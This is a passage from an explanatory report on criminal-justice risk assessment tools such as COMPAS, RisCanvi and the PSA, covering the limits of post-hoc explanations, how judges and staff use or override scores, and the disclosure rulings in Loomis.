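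High fidelity can also mean little if most people have the same label. The error rates that Singh and Castillo reported for RisCanvi imply that it labelled about 8% of the people released in 2019 as high risk. A surrogate that called everyone low risk would match RisCanvi's label for about 92% of them without explaining how RisCanvi assigns its labels.

Rudin concludes from the 90% example that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. This goes too far for the black box, because a bad explanation does not make its predictions less accurate. An agency also has the output of both models, so it can easily find the cases where their labels differ and withhold the explanation. But then 100 of every 1,000 people would get no reasons. For the other 900, the matching labels would not show that the two models reached the same label in the same way, and this is much harder to check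 when one of the models is too complicated to follow.

### Factors that matter only in the explanation

An explanation can give weight to a factor that the model does not use, if that factor is closely correlated with one that it does. Rudin imagines a black-box model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in American criminal records, a surrogate that predicts arrest for Black people could match many of the model's predictions. A judge who read that explanation would believe that the model penalised the defendant for being Black, even though it did not use race.

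SHAP can make a similar mistake when it fills in unknown facts. *RelShap* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that had two inputs, age and life stage, but whose predictions for people who could exist depended only on age. The standard version of SHAP filled in life stage without regard to age, so 31.8% of its combinations were impossible, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" stage. The model behaved differently for these impossible people, and SHAP attributed the difference to life stage. Two versions designed to avoid such combinations reduced them to about 5%, but still often ranked life stage above age. Recidivism records also contain many related facts. If SHAP filled in a 19-year-old's age at first arrest from another person's file, it might test the model on a 19-year-old first arrested at 30.

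Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that researchers have shown that explanation tools can also hide a classifier's use of race.

### The dispute over race in COMPAS

The best-known argument about a surrogate in criminal justice concerns COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County. They could not see the formula, so they fitted their own logistic regression to the scores, with race as an input. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher score for future crime of any kind, and 77% more likely to get a higher score for future violent crime, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended. The journalists took these differences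 as evidence that the formula was biased.

Rudin and colleagues replied in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in January 2020. They repeated ProPublica's regression and also found a large weight for race, but they argued that this was a fact about the fitted model and did not show that COMPAS depended on race. The regression assumed that scores change with age in a straight line, while their analysis suggested a curve that is steeper for young people. Black defendants in the county were also younger on the whole than White defendants.

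An invented example shows how these two facts can make race appear to matter. Suppose a black box does not use race and gives everyone aged 20 a score of 10 and everyone aged 40 or 60 a score of 4. The data contain equal numbers of people of each age, and 80% of the 20-year-olds but only 20% of the others are Black. An analyst fits a surrogate that changes the score by a fixed amount for each year of age and by another fixed amount for being Black. A straight line based on age alone would predict too low a score at 20 and too high a score at 40. The surrogate can correct part of this error by adding points for being Black, because most of the 20-year-olds are Black and most of the 40-year-olds are not. The best fit gives Black people about 1.1 extra points, although the black box gives people of the same age the same score.

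To test whether COMPAS depends on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from each score and tried to predict the remainder. For general recidivism, boosted trees predicted it almost as well without race as with it, with typical errors of 0.520 and 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

This reply is persuasive about ProPublica's inference but does not clear COMPAS. Adding race reduced the error only slightly, but it did so in all eight comparisons (four methods on each of two scores). Rudin and colleagues also had no answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drug use. COMPAS asks people how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers may differ by race. They acknowledge that they could not verify their reconstruction, which was itself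 an attempt to explain a black box from outside.

Fisher and others analysed all the models of a certain kind that closely imitate COMPAS, to find the ones that depend most and least on race. Many different formulas can reproduce the same scores, which is the Rashomon effect applied to copies of a model instead of models of the world. So no one can tell from the scores alone which formula the company uses. If the company had published its formula, anyone could have checked in minutes whether race was an input, though finding out whether other answers stood in for race would still have required data.

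### ProPublica's finding about error rates

ProPublica's other main finding came from comparing the labels with what people did over the next two years. COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants, while White defendants more often got a low-risk label and then reoffended. This comparison uses only labels and outcomes, not a surrogate, so a mistake in the regression could not have produced the difference.

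Rudin and colleagues also object to this finding because the error rates do not take age or criminal history into account. They show that a model using only age would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by this measure. They argue that ProPublica should have allowed for both factors here because it had done so in its regression.

This argument changes how the gap might be interpreted but does not remove it. A young Black person wrongly labelled high risk may spend longer in jail whether the cause is age or race. Whether the gap is unfair depends on what a fair tool should equalise. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that if groups' recorded rates of recidivism differ, a tool cannot have calibrated scores, equal error rates and equal shares of people labelled high risk all at once. Wang and colleagues write that other researchers did not validate ProPublica's findings, citing this reply and two from 2016.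 That is a reasonable verdict on the claim that COMPAS itself depends on race, but it is too broad when applied to the error rates.

### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same person's score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about 4,937 defendants. They trained models, including a neural network, to predict from seven facts whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high or low risk, then compared how the methods ranked those facts.

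For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed at least as much as they did for a logistic regression on the same data, which suggests that complex models may be harder to explain consistently.

Explanation methods can disagree even when none has made an error, because they measure different things. Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for each prior arrest, and a man has four arrests, which is the average. LIME reports a weight of 2 points per arrest. SHAP assigns his arrests a contribution of zero, because they do not move his prediction away from the average. A lawyer who receives two lists of "most important factors" would have no way to know that both are right.

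Specialists also have trouble when explanations disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements in their work. In a separate online study, the researchers showed specialists pairs of explanations for COMPAS data and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the specialists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

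SHAP can also give different explanations for the same prediction when it is run again. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times for the same person and the same trained model, each time filling in unknown facts from a new sample of 100 records. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, with a neural network as the black box, the top factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Choosing the sample more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, about credit and diabetes, the most important factor stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. None of the data came from criminal justice, so the size of the problem for risk tools is unknown.

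The shares changed little from run to run. The ranking changed because several factors had nearly equal shares, so a factor with 5.1 points in one run might have 4.9 in the next and lose first place. Printing the shares with their usual variation would mislead readers less than a ranked list, and Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting results from several runs. Making the runs agree is not enough, because when they replaced the random records with a few typical cases, the results became much steadier but the top three factors often differed from those SHAP gave with the full data.

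### Shares of credit as causes or advice

In the example with two orders, prior arrests got 25 of the 40 points. Withholding the prisoner's arrest record from the model would lower its prediction by 30 points, from 80% to 50%. Entering a record with no arrests could lower it further. The 25 points are therefore not the amount by which his risk would fall without those arrests, though he might read them that way.

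The difference can be much larger when factors interact. In the invented data on supervision after release, 70% of unsupervised people with long records had a new arrest, compared with 10% of those who were supervised. For people with short records, these figures were reversed. The model predicts a 70% risk for an unsupervised man with a long record, 30 points above the average of 40%. SHAP attributes 15 of those points to his record and 15 to the lack of supervision. A parole officer might therefore expect supervision to lower his risk by 15 points, but it would lower the model's prediction by 60.

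A supervised man with a short record also has a risk of 70%, and SHAP attributes 15 points to his short record and 15 to his supervision. An officer comparing the two explanations would see that a long record raises the risk in one and a short record raises it in the other. Each explanation is correct for the man it describes, but neither shows that the risk depends on the combination of record and supervision.

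Selbæk and Hammer prove a related result about explanations that show one curve for each factor. If the factors are independent, the curves for their average effects are the best possible summary of that type, and they miss exactly the part of the model that depends on combinations of factors. An officer who sees only the curves therefore loses as much as if the developer had fitted a model without combinations, even though the black box can still use combinations to predict. The result does not hold when factors are related, as age and prior arrests are, so for a risk tool the curves may not even be the best summary of their type.

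Even the 60-point drop describes how the model behaves and may not hold in the real world. Courts may have ordered supervision for people with short records who already worried them, for reasons that nobody recorded. Supervision would then indicate danger in that group without causing it, and ending it would not make anyone safer. SHAP cannot distinguish an indicator from a cause, because it only measures how the model's predictions respond to its inputs.

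A counterfactual such as "with two fewer arrests" looks more like advice, but it helps a defendant only if two of the arrests on his record belong to somebody else or a court can remove them. The change may also be impossible on its own. When Cheon and colleagues tested what would happen if New York defendants cleared their records, they had to change the other entries to match, because nobody can have three prior felonies and no prior arrests.

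In most cases where clearing a person's record did not change the prediction, Cheon and colleagues traced the result to two other inputs, age at release and a history of drug abuse. The counterfactual explanation for such a person might be only that an older man would have had a better result.

### How much one explanation reveals about the model

Günther and colleagues ask what a person learns about a model from one explanation. They start with all the models that could have produced the person's prediction, then remove those for which the explanation would have been different. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group than the original group. They measure flexibility by how closely the best model in a group can match labels assigned by coin toss to n random people.

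Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can give each of the n people a separate tiny leaf, so the shares SHAP assigns to one prisoner's features put no useful limit on what the model predicts for the others. If the tree has a maximum depth, SHAP becomes informative once n is large enough. They conjecture that useful explanations for every person exist only if the model is already simple. This is close to Rudin's argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the same as the model, making the black box unnecessary.

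The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, as height does, but most entries on a recidivism form are whole numbers or ticked boxes. It also concerns only what an explanation reveals about predictions for other people, so a prisoner who wants to know whether the tool counted his disciplinary record may still learn something from his own shares. But an auditor could not use one prisoner's shares to work out how a very deep model treats age in general. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose limits on the model's complexity, or guarantee that explanations differ only slightly between similar people.

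### Where these methods help

Post-hoc methods are easiest to defend as tools for developers. For example, the Catalan training records for 2015 to 2018 contained only reoffenders. If a black box had used the year of release as an input, it could have learned that people released in those years always reoffend. SHAP would probably have ranked the year among the most important inputs, and a developer would have seen that something was wrong. The explanation would not have to be exact, since the developer would check the data, and a false alarm would waste only a little time. However, Krishna and colleagues cite research in which data scientists misunderstood such tools and could not use them well to find faults.

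For text and images, a post-hoc explanation may be the only one available. A point table cannot easily take a police report or a photograph as input, and the most accurate models for such material are usually neural networks. Rudin accepts that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model, can show what the model left out, but it does not show how the model used the rest. In her example, one photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". She also argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

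In tests by Krishna and colleagues, the methods also disagreed most on text. When applied to a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, while other methods disagreed about individual pixels.

Developers can at least test whether an explanation fits the model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses such tests for software that classifies legal documents. In one test, the researcher gives the model only the words that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A researcher can also hide those words and measure how much the prediction changes. These tests matter because a coherent explanation can make arbitrary reasoning look like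 a legal principle.

Selbæk and Hammer propose a stricter test, in which they try to rebuild the model's predictions for new cases from the explanation alone. SHAP did best on 13 real datasets, none of them about crime. They also checked other common quality measures by damaging explanations on purpose, and some of the measures gave the damaged version a better score. An agency that reports a fidelity score therefore needs to say how it measured fidelity. The test shows only how much information a formula can extract from an explanation, which may be more than a judge would understand.

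The explanations are most dependable for models that are already simple. If a model adds up a contribution from each factor, SHAP recovers each contribution exactly, minus the average for that factor. In the PSA, a pending charge adds 3 points to the total for a new arrest. If a fifth of defendants had a pending charge, the average for that factor would be 0.6 points, and a defendant who had one would get a SHAP value of 2.4. A judge could read the original 3 points from the published table.

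## What judges, police and prison staff do with risk scores

A judge may see in the PSA's table that a pending charge adds three points and still use the score badly. Users also need to rely on a model when it is right and notice when it is wrong. The case for interpretable models partly assumes that understanding a model leads people to do both. Experiments confirm that people understand simple models better, but so far there is little evidence that they use them better as a result. Court records show that judges often set aside even very simple tools, sometimes for good reasons.

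### Understanding a model without using it better

The most direct test concerned apartment prices instead of crime. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 lay people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

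People who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported more confidence in their formula than people with the eight-fact black box did in theirs. Yet on ordinary apartments, they followed the formula's predictions no more closely than the black-box group did. They lost accuracy by departing from the formula, which was on average better than the people who adjusted it.

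The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to see whether people would catch a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate for this apartment was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people missed the odd layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. Two later experiments fit this explanation. When people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those with the clear version corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. They also did so when a line of text warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

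The participants were not professionals, and they received the same fee however well they did. Anyone could spot the model's error from the facts on the screen, without having to find a wrong entry, as Glenn Rodríguez did on his COMPAS form, or add a fact that the model lacked. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that showing people the weights makes them more alert, but they do not show whether the weights help someone who is already looking for a mistake.

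### Lay people forecasting for real defendants

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 lay people to forecast whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each participant judged 40 people from a set of 300 real defendants whom courts had released. The risk score came from a boosted-trees model with an AUC of 0.66, about the same as that of the tools American courts use.

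Each forecast earned 1 − (p − y)² points, where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 50% therefore earns 0.75 whatever happens. The averages were:

| What participants had | Average points |
|---|---|
| The defendant's profile | 0.750 |
| The profile and the risk score | 0.774 |
| The profile, then the score after a first forecast | 0.782 |
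| The profile and the score, then the true outcome | 0.751 |
| *The risk score with no human* | *0.803* |

Another group saw the score with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it. Their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who saw the score alone. The list was a post-hoc explanation of a black box, so the result does not show how accurate people would have been with a point table.

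Even the best group scored barely higher than someone would have by answering 30% for every defendant. About 32% of the 300 defendants missed court or were arrested, so that person would have averaged 0.781. Participants may have ranked defendants better than these averages suggest, because overestimating everyone's risk also lowers the score.

Participants could not tell when to trust the score. Those shown the bare score or the explained one relied on it less for the defendants it predicted better. They also used the score differently by race. When it was higher than the forecast people typically made without it, those shown the bare score moved halfway towards it for Black defendants and 12% of the way for White defendants. If the usual forecast was 30% and the score was 50%, they would have forecast 40% for a Black defendant and about 32% for a White one. This gap was much smaller among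 people who made their own forecast before seeing the score.

### Prison staff and the RisCanvi experiment

Professionals might do better than lay people. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compared 541 people from an online panel in Catalonia with 68 recruited for their background. Of the 68, 25 worked in or studied data science, and most of the other 43 were professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department. Participants read 23 facts about each of 11 prisoners, adapted from real records, and estimated the risk of a violent reoffence. All but a small control group then saw the prediction of a logistic regression built on RisCanvi's factors and could revise their estimates.

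Among the 68 professionals, the average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the prediction. Only three of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, which gives 24 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, so on average each professional ranked fewer than two more pairs correctly. In one round of the online study, the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.67, but a control group of 17 people who never saw a prediction reached 0.65. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expect help may put less effort into their first estimate. The tool may therefore improve accuracy by less than the difference between first and revised estimates, and the professionals had no control group.

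Staff with expertise in crime or prisons changed 37% of their estimates, the online participants about 26% and the data scientists 13%. In group discussions afterwards, participants said they had gone through the first cases quickly but slowed down when the prediction was far from their own. The staff also said they kept their estimate when they felt sure of it. Scores on a short numeracy test did not correlate with accuracy.

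Participants never saw the regression's weights, so the study measures the value of seeing a model's prediction, not of seeing how the model works. Even with the prediction, the 68 participants did slightly worse than the regression, which had an AUC of 0.75 on most versions of the cases. People who were given a model's prediction also did worse than the model alone in the experiments on apartments and defendants.

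All three experiments were bound to favour the model, because participants knew little that it did not. A parole officer who has met the prisoner may know much more. The same limit applies to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), which combined COMPAS scores with lay people's forecasts for the same defendants. The two often differed, but combining them did not improve predictions much. Lay people without a score can sometimes match an algorithm, as Dressel and Farid found for COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated their experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets.

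### Sentencing in Virginia

Field studies can include what judges learn from the file and the hearing. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended diversion, a sentence other than jail or prison, for people with low scores, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cut-off for diversion. They have almost the same risk, so any sharp difference in sentences between the two groups must come from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

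Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, which left the overall rate of incarceration unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that recidivism fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the more dangerous people. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Age is much of the explanation. Youth raises the risk score a lot, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After the tool arrived, young defendants became four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may understand the score but disagree with its use. In the *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac compare defendants who had the same judge, risk score and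 recommended sentence. Young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than others, and Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others. The racial gap is much harder to defend as mercy or as any other legitimate goal.

The tool also predicted barely better than chance (AUC 0.579), partly because it covered only people with fairly similar, low-level offences. A random forest with many more inputs, including race, had an AUC of only 0.591. The judges who lost interest in the score therefore missed little information, and a black-box model would hardly have given them more.

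The 2024 version of the study again reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In its simulations, if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, fewer people would have been incarcerated, but young people would have received longer sentences.

### Bail in Kentucky

The effect of a risk tool can fade quickly, as it did in Kentucky. From 2011 the state required judges to consider a pretrial risk score based on a short list of yes-or-no questions, each worth a number of points. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* lists 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

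In the months after the change, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). More than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016. The total number of people released changed less, presumably because some of those released without bail would otherwise have paid it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* puts the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants at 63% before the change and 67% after it. The rate would have been 100% if judges had always followed the tool.

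The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the tool in most of these cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found very large variation between judges in both Kentucky and Virginia. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that courts released defendants without money conditions in 5% of cases in McCracken County and 68% in Martin County. Some of that gap may come from differences in the cases, but using the same point table clearly did not lead courts to adopt the same release practices.

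Uneven use of risk scores can widen racial gaps even if each judge treats everyone alike. Suppose judges in a mostly White county follow 60% of the recommendations for release, and judges in a mostly Black county follow 30%. Across the two counties, White defendants will then benefit more from the tool than Black defendants. Green and Chen cite an analysis in which racial disparities in pretrial outcomes grew after Kentucky judges began to use risk scores.

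Judges outside Kentucky also disregard risk tools. *Judging Risk* reports a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In Pennsylvania, where the form does not show judges the score, Pruss learned from interviews that they overwhelmingly ignore the sentencing tool. She attributes this more to local habits and the way the courts pass the information on than to distrust of algorithms.

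### Whether overrides improve decisions

An override is useful if the judge has relevant information that the tool doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with data from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large American city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges got worse results, measured by misconduct before trial, than the algorithm would have achieved. Most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

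The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant facts outside the score and were less likely to overreact to striking events. This supports the argument that a decision-maker should be able to add missing facts, but also suggests that few do this well. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, all the judges had access to both the score and reports on the defendant.

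*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a randomised trial in Wisconsin to compare bail decisions in cases where the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) with decisions in cases where the judge did not. Having the PSA did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. The PSA's recommendations were often harsher than the judge's decisions, and following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than leaving them to the judge.

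The two studies used different tools, courts and statistical methods, so they don't contradict each other. An agency has to check whether its own overrides help or harm, which is difficult without knowing what information the judge had. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, in which the researchers could see all the information available to the judge.

Both studies also evaluate decisions mainly by what defendants did afterwards. The Virginia judges who spared young people would do badly by that measure even if the public shared their view of youth. A fair audit would have to separate overrides based on a different forecast from those based on a different goal. A court could make this possible by asking judges to record which kind each override was.

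### Why people defer to a score or set it aside

Spanish police override their risk tool far less often than Kentucky judges do. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, officers fill in a questionnaire in a system called VioGén, which computes one of five levels of risk of further violence. The level determines how much protection she gets. In an external audit published in 2022, the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the level VioGén computed in about 95% of cases.

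This figure could reflect automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, but officers may also have looked at the cases and agreed with the ratings. Officers can raise a rating but not lower it, so they have to keep any rating they think is too high. To measure automation bias, researchers would need cases in which the rating was wrong and the officer had the information to see it.

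Risk labels themselves affect decisions, as the jump in sentences at Virginia's cut-off showed. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates dropped where the advice changed from release to detention. Labels may affect some people more than others. Green and Chen cite research from Broward County in which judges punished Black defendants more than White defendants for crossing into a higher risk category.

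Users may ignore scores in the middle of the scale. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This may be sensible, since a middling score adds little to what a caseworker already believes, but most of the scale may then hardly influence decisions.

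Fear of blame pushes judges toward harsher sentences. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who then reoffends than for locking up someone who would have done no harm. A low score can protect the judge from that blame. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which the guidelines used only to allow longer sentences. Yet sentences for this group fell overall, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores let judges be lenient with less fear of blame.

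*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides better evidence for this explanation by comparing Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the borderline. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer from blame when they can point to official advice. If so, a one-line recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's understanding of the score.

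Judges can also use a score to justify a decision they already wanted to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively, to support punitive measures. It links this to pressures such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A busy judge can cite a high score in seconds, but explaining why a low score is wrong takes longer, so it is easier not to mention the low score.

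Staff who fill in the form can override a tool without leaving a record. In discussions held by Portela and colleagues, Catalan professionals said they sometimes "compensate" for a high value on one item with a lower one on another, so that the result matches their own view of the prisoner. Official statistics would count such a case as agreement with the tool. Clear item weights would make this easier, which is a drawback of interpretability, but a published table of weights would also help a supervisor spot answers that do not fit the file. The psychologists in the same discussions had the opposite worry, that a judge might discard their report and go by the score.

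In research on frontline pretrial staff, Riley (2024) cites earlier findings that staff overrides can disadvantage Black or older defendants, although in child welfare they may sometimes correct a tool's bias.

A risk score can change how much weight people give to risk when they make a decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an online experiment with 2,140 lay people who made simulated government decisions. Those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, which in a bail hearing would include the defendant's liberty before any conviction. People may therefore forecast more accurately with a score and still make a decision that they would have thought too harsh without one.

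### What the field studies leave open

Most of the field evidence comes from tools that fit on a sheet of paper, such as Kentucky's list of questions, the Virginia worksheet and the PSA. These studies show that judges can ignore a readable tool, apply it unevenly or cite it selectively. None of the studies compared readable tools with black boxes, so they do not show that judges would have used a black box any better.

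A court system could run that comparison without buying a new tool. It could compute the same score for every defendant and randomly assign judges to see either the risk level alone or the risk level and the points behind it. Researchers would check how often each group of judges noticed naturally occurring wrong entries, without planting any. They would also need to track what happened to the defendants. Without such a trial, the best evidence comparing clear and opaque models comes from people estimating apartment prices.

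Even if the result were disappointing, there would still be reason to publish the points. Defence lawyers, unlike busy judges, have a motive to look for mistakes, and the experiments on users did not include anyone in that position.

### Presentation and training

The best-supported change is to have users make their own estimate before they see the score. In the experiment with real defendants, this helped only as much as improving the risk score by about 0.9%, but it also led to an 81.5% reduction in the racial gap in how people responded to a high score. In the apartment experiments, making a first estimate was associated with better detection of the clear model's errors. Estimating first takes time, however, and an officer in a hurry might enter any number to reach the next screen.

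Warnings about unusual cases also helped people to correct a model's mistakes. A risk tool could flag a combination of facts that was rare in the records used to build it, such as a first arrest at 60 for a violent crime. Software can check for this automatically, but users would probably start dismissing the warnings unread if there were too many. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them, but they have not tested this. A court that tried it would still need to give the defence the full table.

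Showing risk as a number may be better than showing it as a label, though the evidence is mixed. Portela and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians preferred words such as "high risk" but people predicted more accurately from numbers. In their own experiment, adding numbers to the labels did not change the AUC. But labels hide disagreement about what the words mean. Some of the Catalan professionals considered any risk above 30% high, while some of the data scientists did not consider even 50% high. Printing the percentage beside the label would at least make such differences visible.

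Telling participants the true outcome after every forecast, a seemingly obvious way to train them, wiped out nearly all the benefit of the risk score. After the first case, many answered 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome was a yes or a no. People who made their own forecasts and then saw the risk score gradually got better at forecasting before they saw it. A course for custody officers could use the same exercise with old cases and show results for groups of similar people, so that officers learn that a 30% risk means the predicted outcome happens for about three in ten such people.

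## What courts and legislation require to be disclosed

A defence lawyer can check a risk score for mistakes only if the court or agency discloses enough information about it. How much they must disclose depends on the jurisdiction and the stage of the case. Wisconsin lets judges consider a score at sentencing even when nobody in the courtroom knows the formula, while Idaho forbids secret formulas in tools used for bail. European law includes rights to an explanation, but some of them do not apply to police and prisons.

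### Loomis and his three claims

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to take the dropped charges into account at sentencing. A report prepared for the judge included high COMPAS scores for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

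The judge mentioned the scores anyway when he ruled out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, in three ways.

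Loomis first claimed that he could not check the accuracy of a score with a secret formula. He relied on a 1977 case in which US Supreme Court justices found that a Florida judge had violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on a report the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check these answers and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

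That reply covers only the inputs. Loomis could have found a wrong arrest count, but he could not have worked out how much correcting it would lower any of the three scores. According to the company's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts such as drug use and criminal associates, but the guide did not give the weight of any of these.

The second claim was that a defendant has a right to an individual sentence, while COMPAS describes groups. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. The court held that a score could raise a due-process problem if the judge used it as the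 deciding factor in the sentence, but that as one factor among several it gave the judge more information.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He believed that the formula counted being a man as a risk factor, while the state said that it scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The two sides could not settle this because the formula was secret, and the court ruled without knowing who was right. It concluded that using sex made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The court did not decide whether using sex violated the constitution's equal protection clause, because Loomis had not brought a claim under it.

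### Warnings in place of the formula

No justice dissented. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when they look for low-risk people to divert from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that includes COMPAS scores has to list these limits and give the judge five warnings:

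- The company has kept the weights and the scoring method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and it needs regular checks as populations change.
- The developers intended it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

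The limits are hard to enforce. The judge had cited the scores while ruling out probation, which comes close to using them to choose prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted his later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without them, a claim nobody can test. The warnings also don't address Brandon Garrett's objection that judges have little basis for deciding when to discount a score.

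Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they turned down a brief that Northpointe offered to file. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

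The justices also said they could not evaluate the research, which was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study in the same prison system found that the general score reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence score did not.

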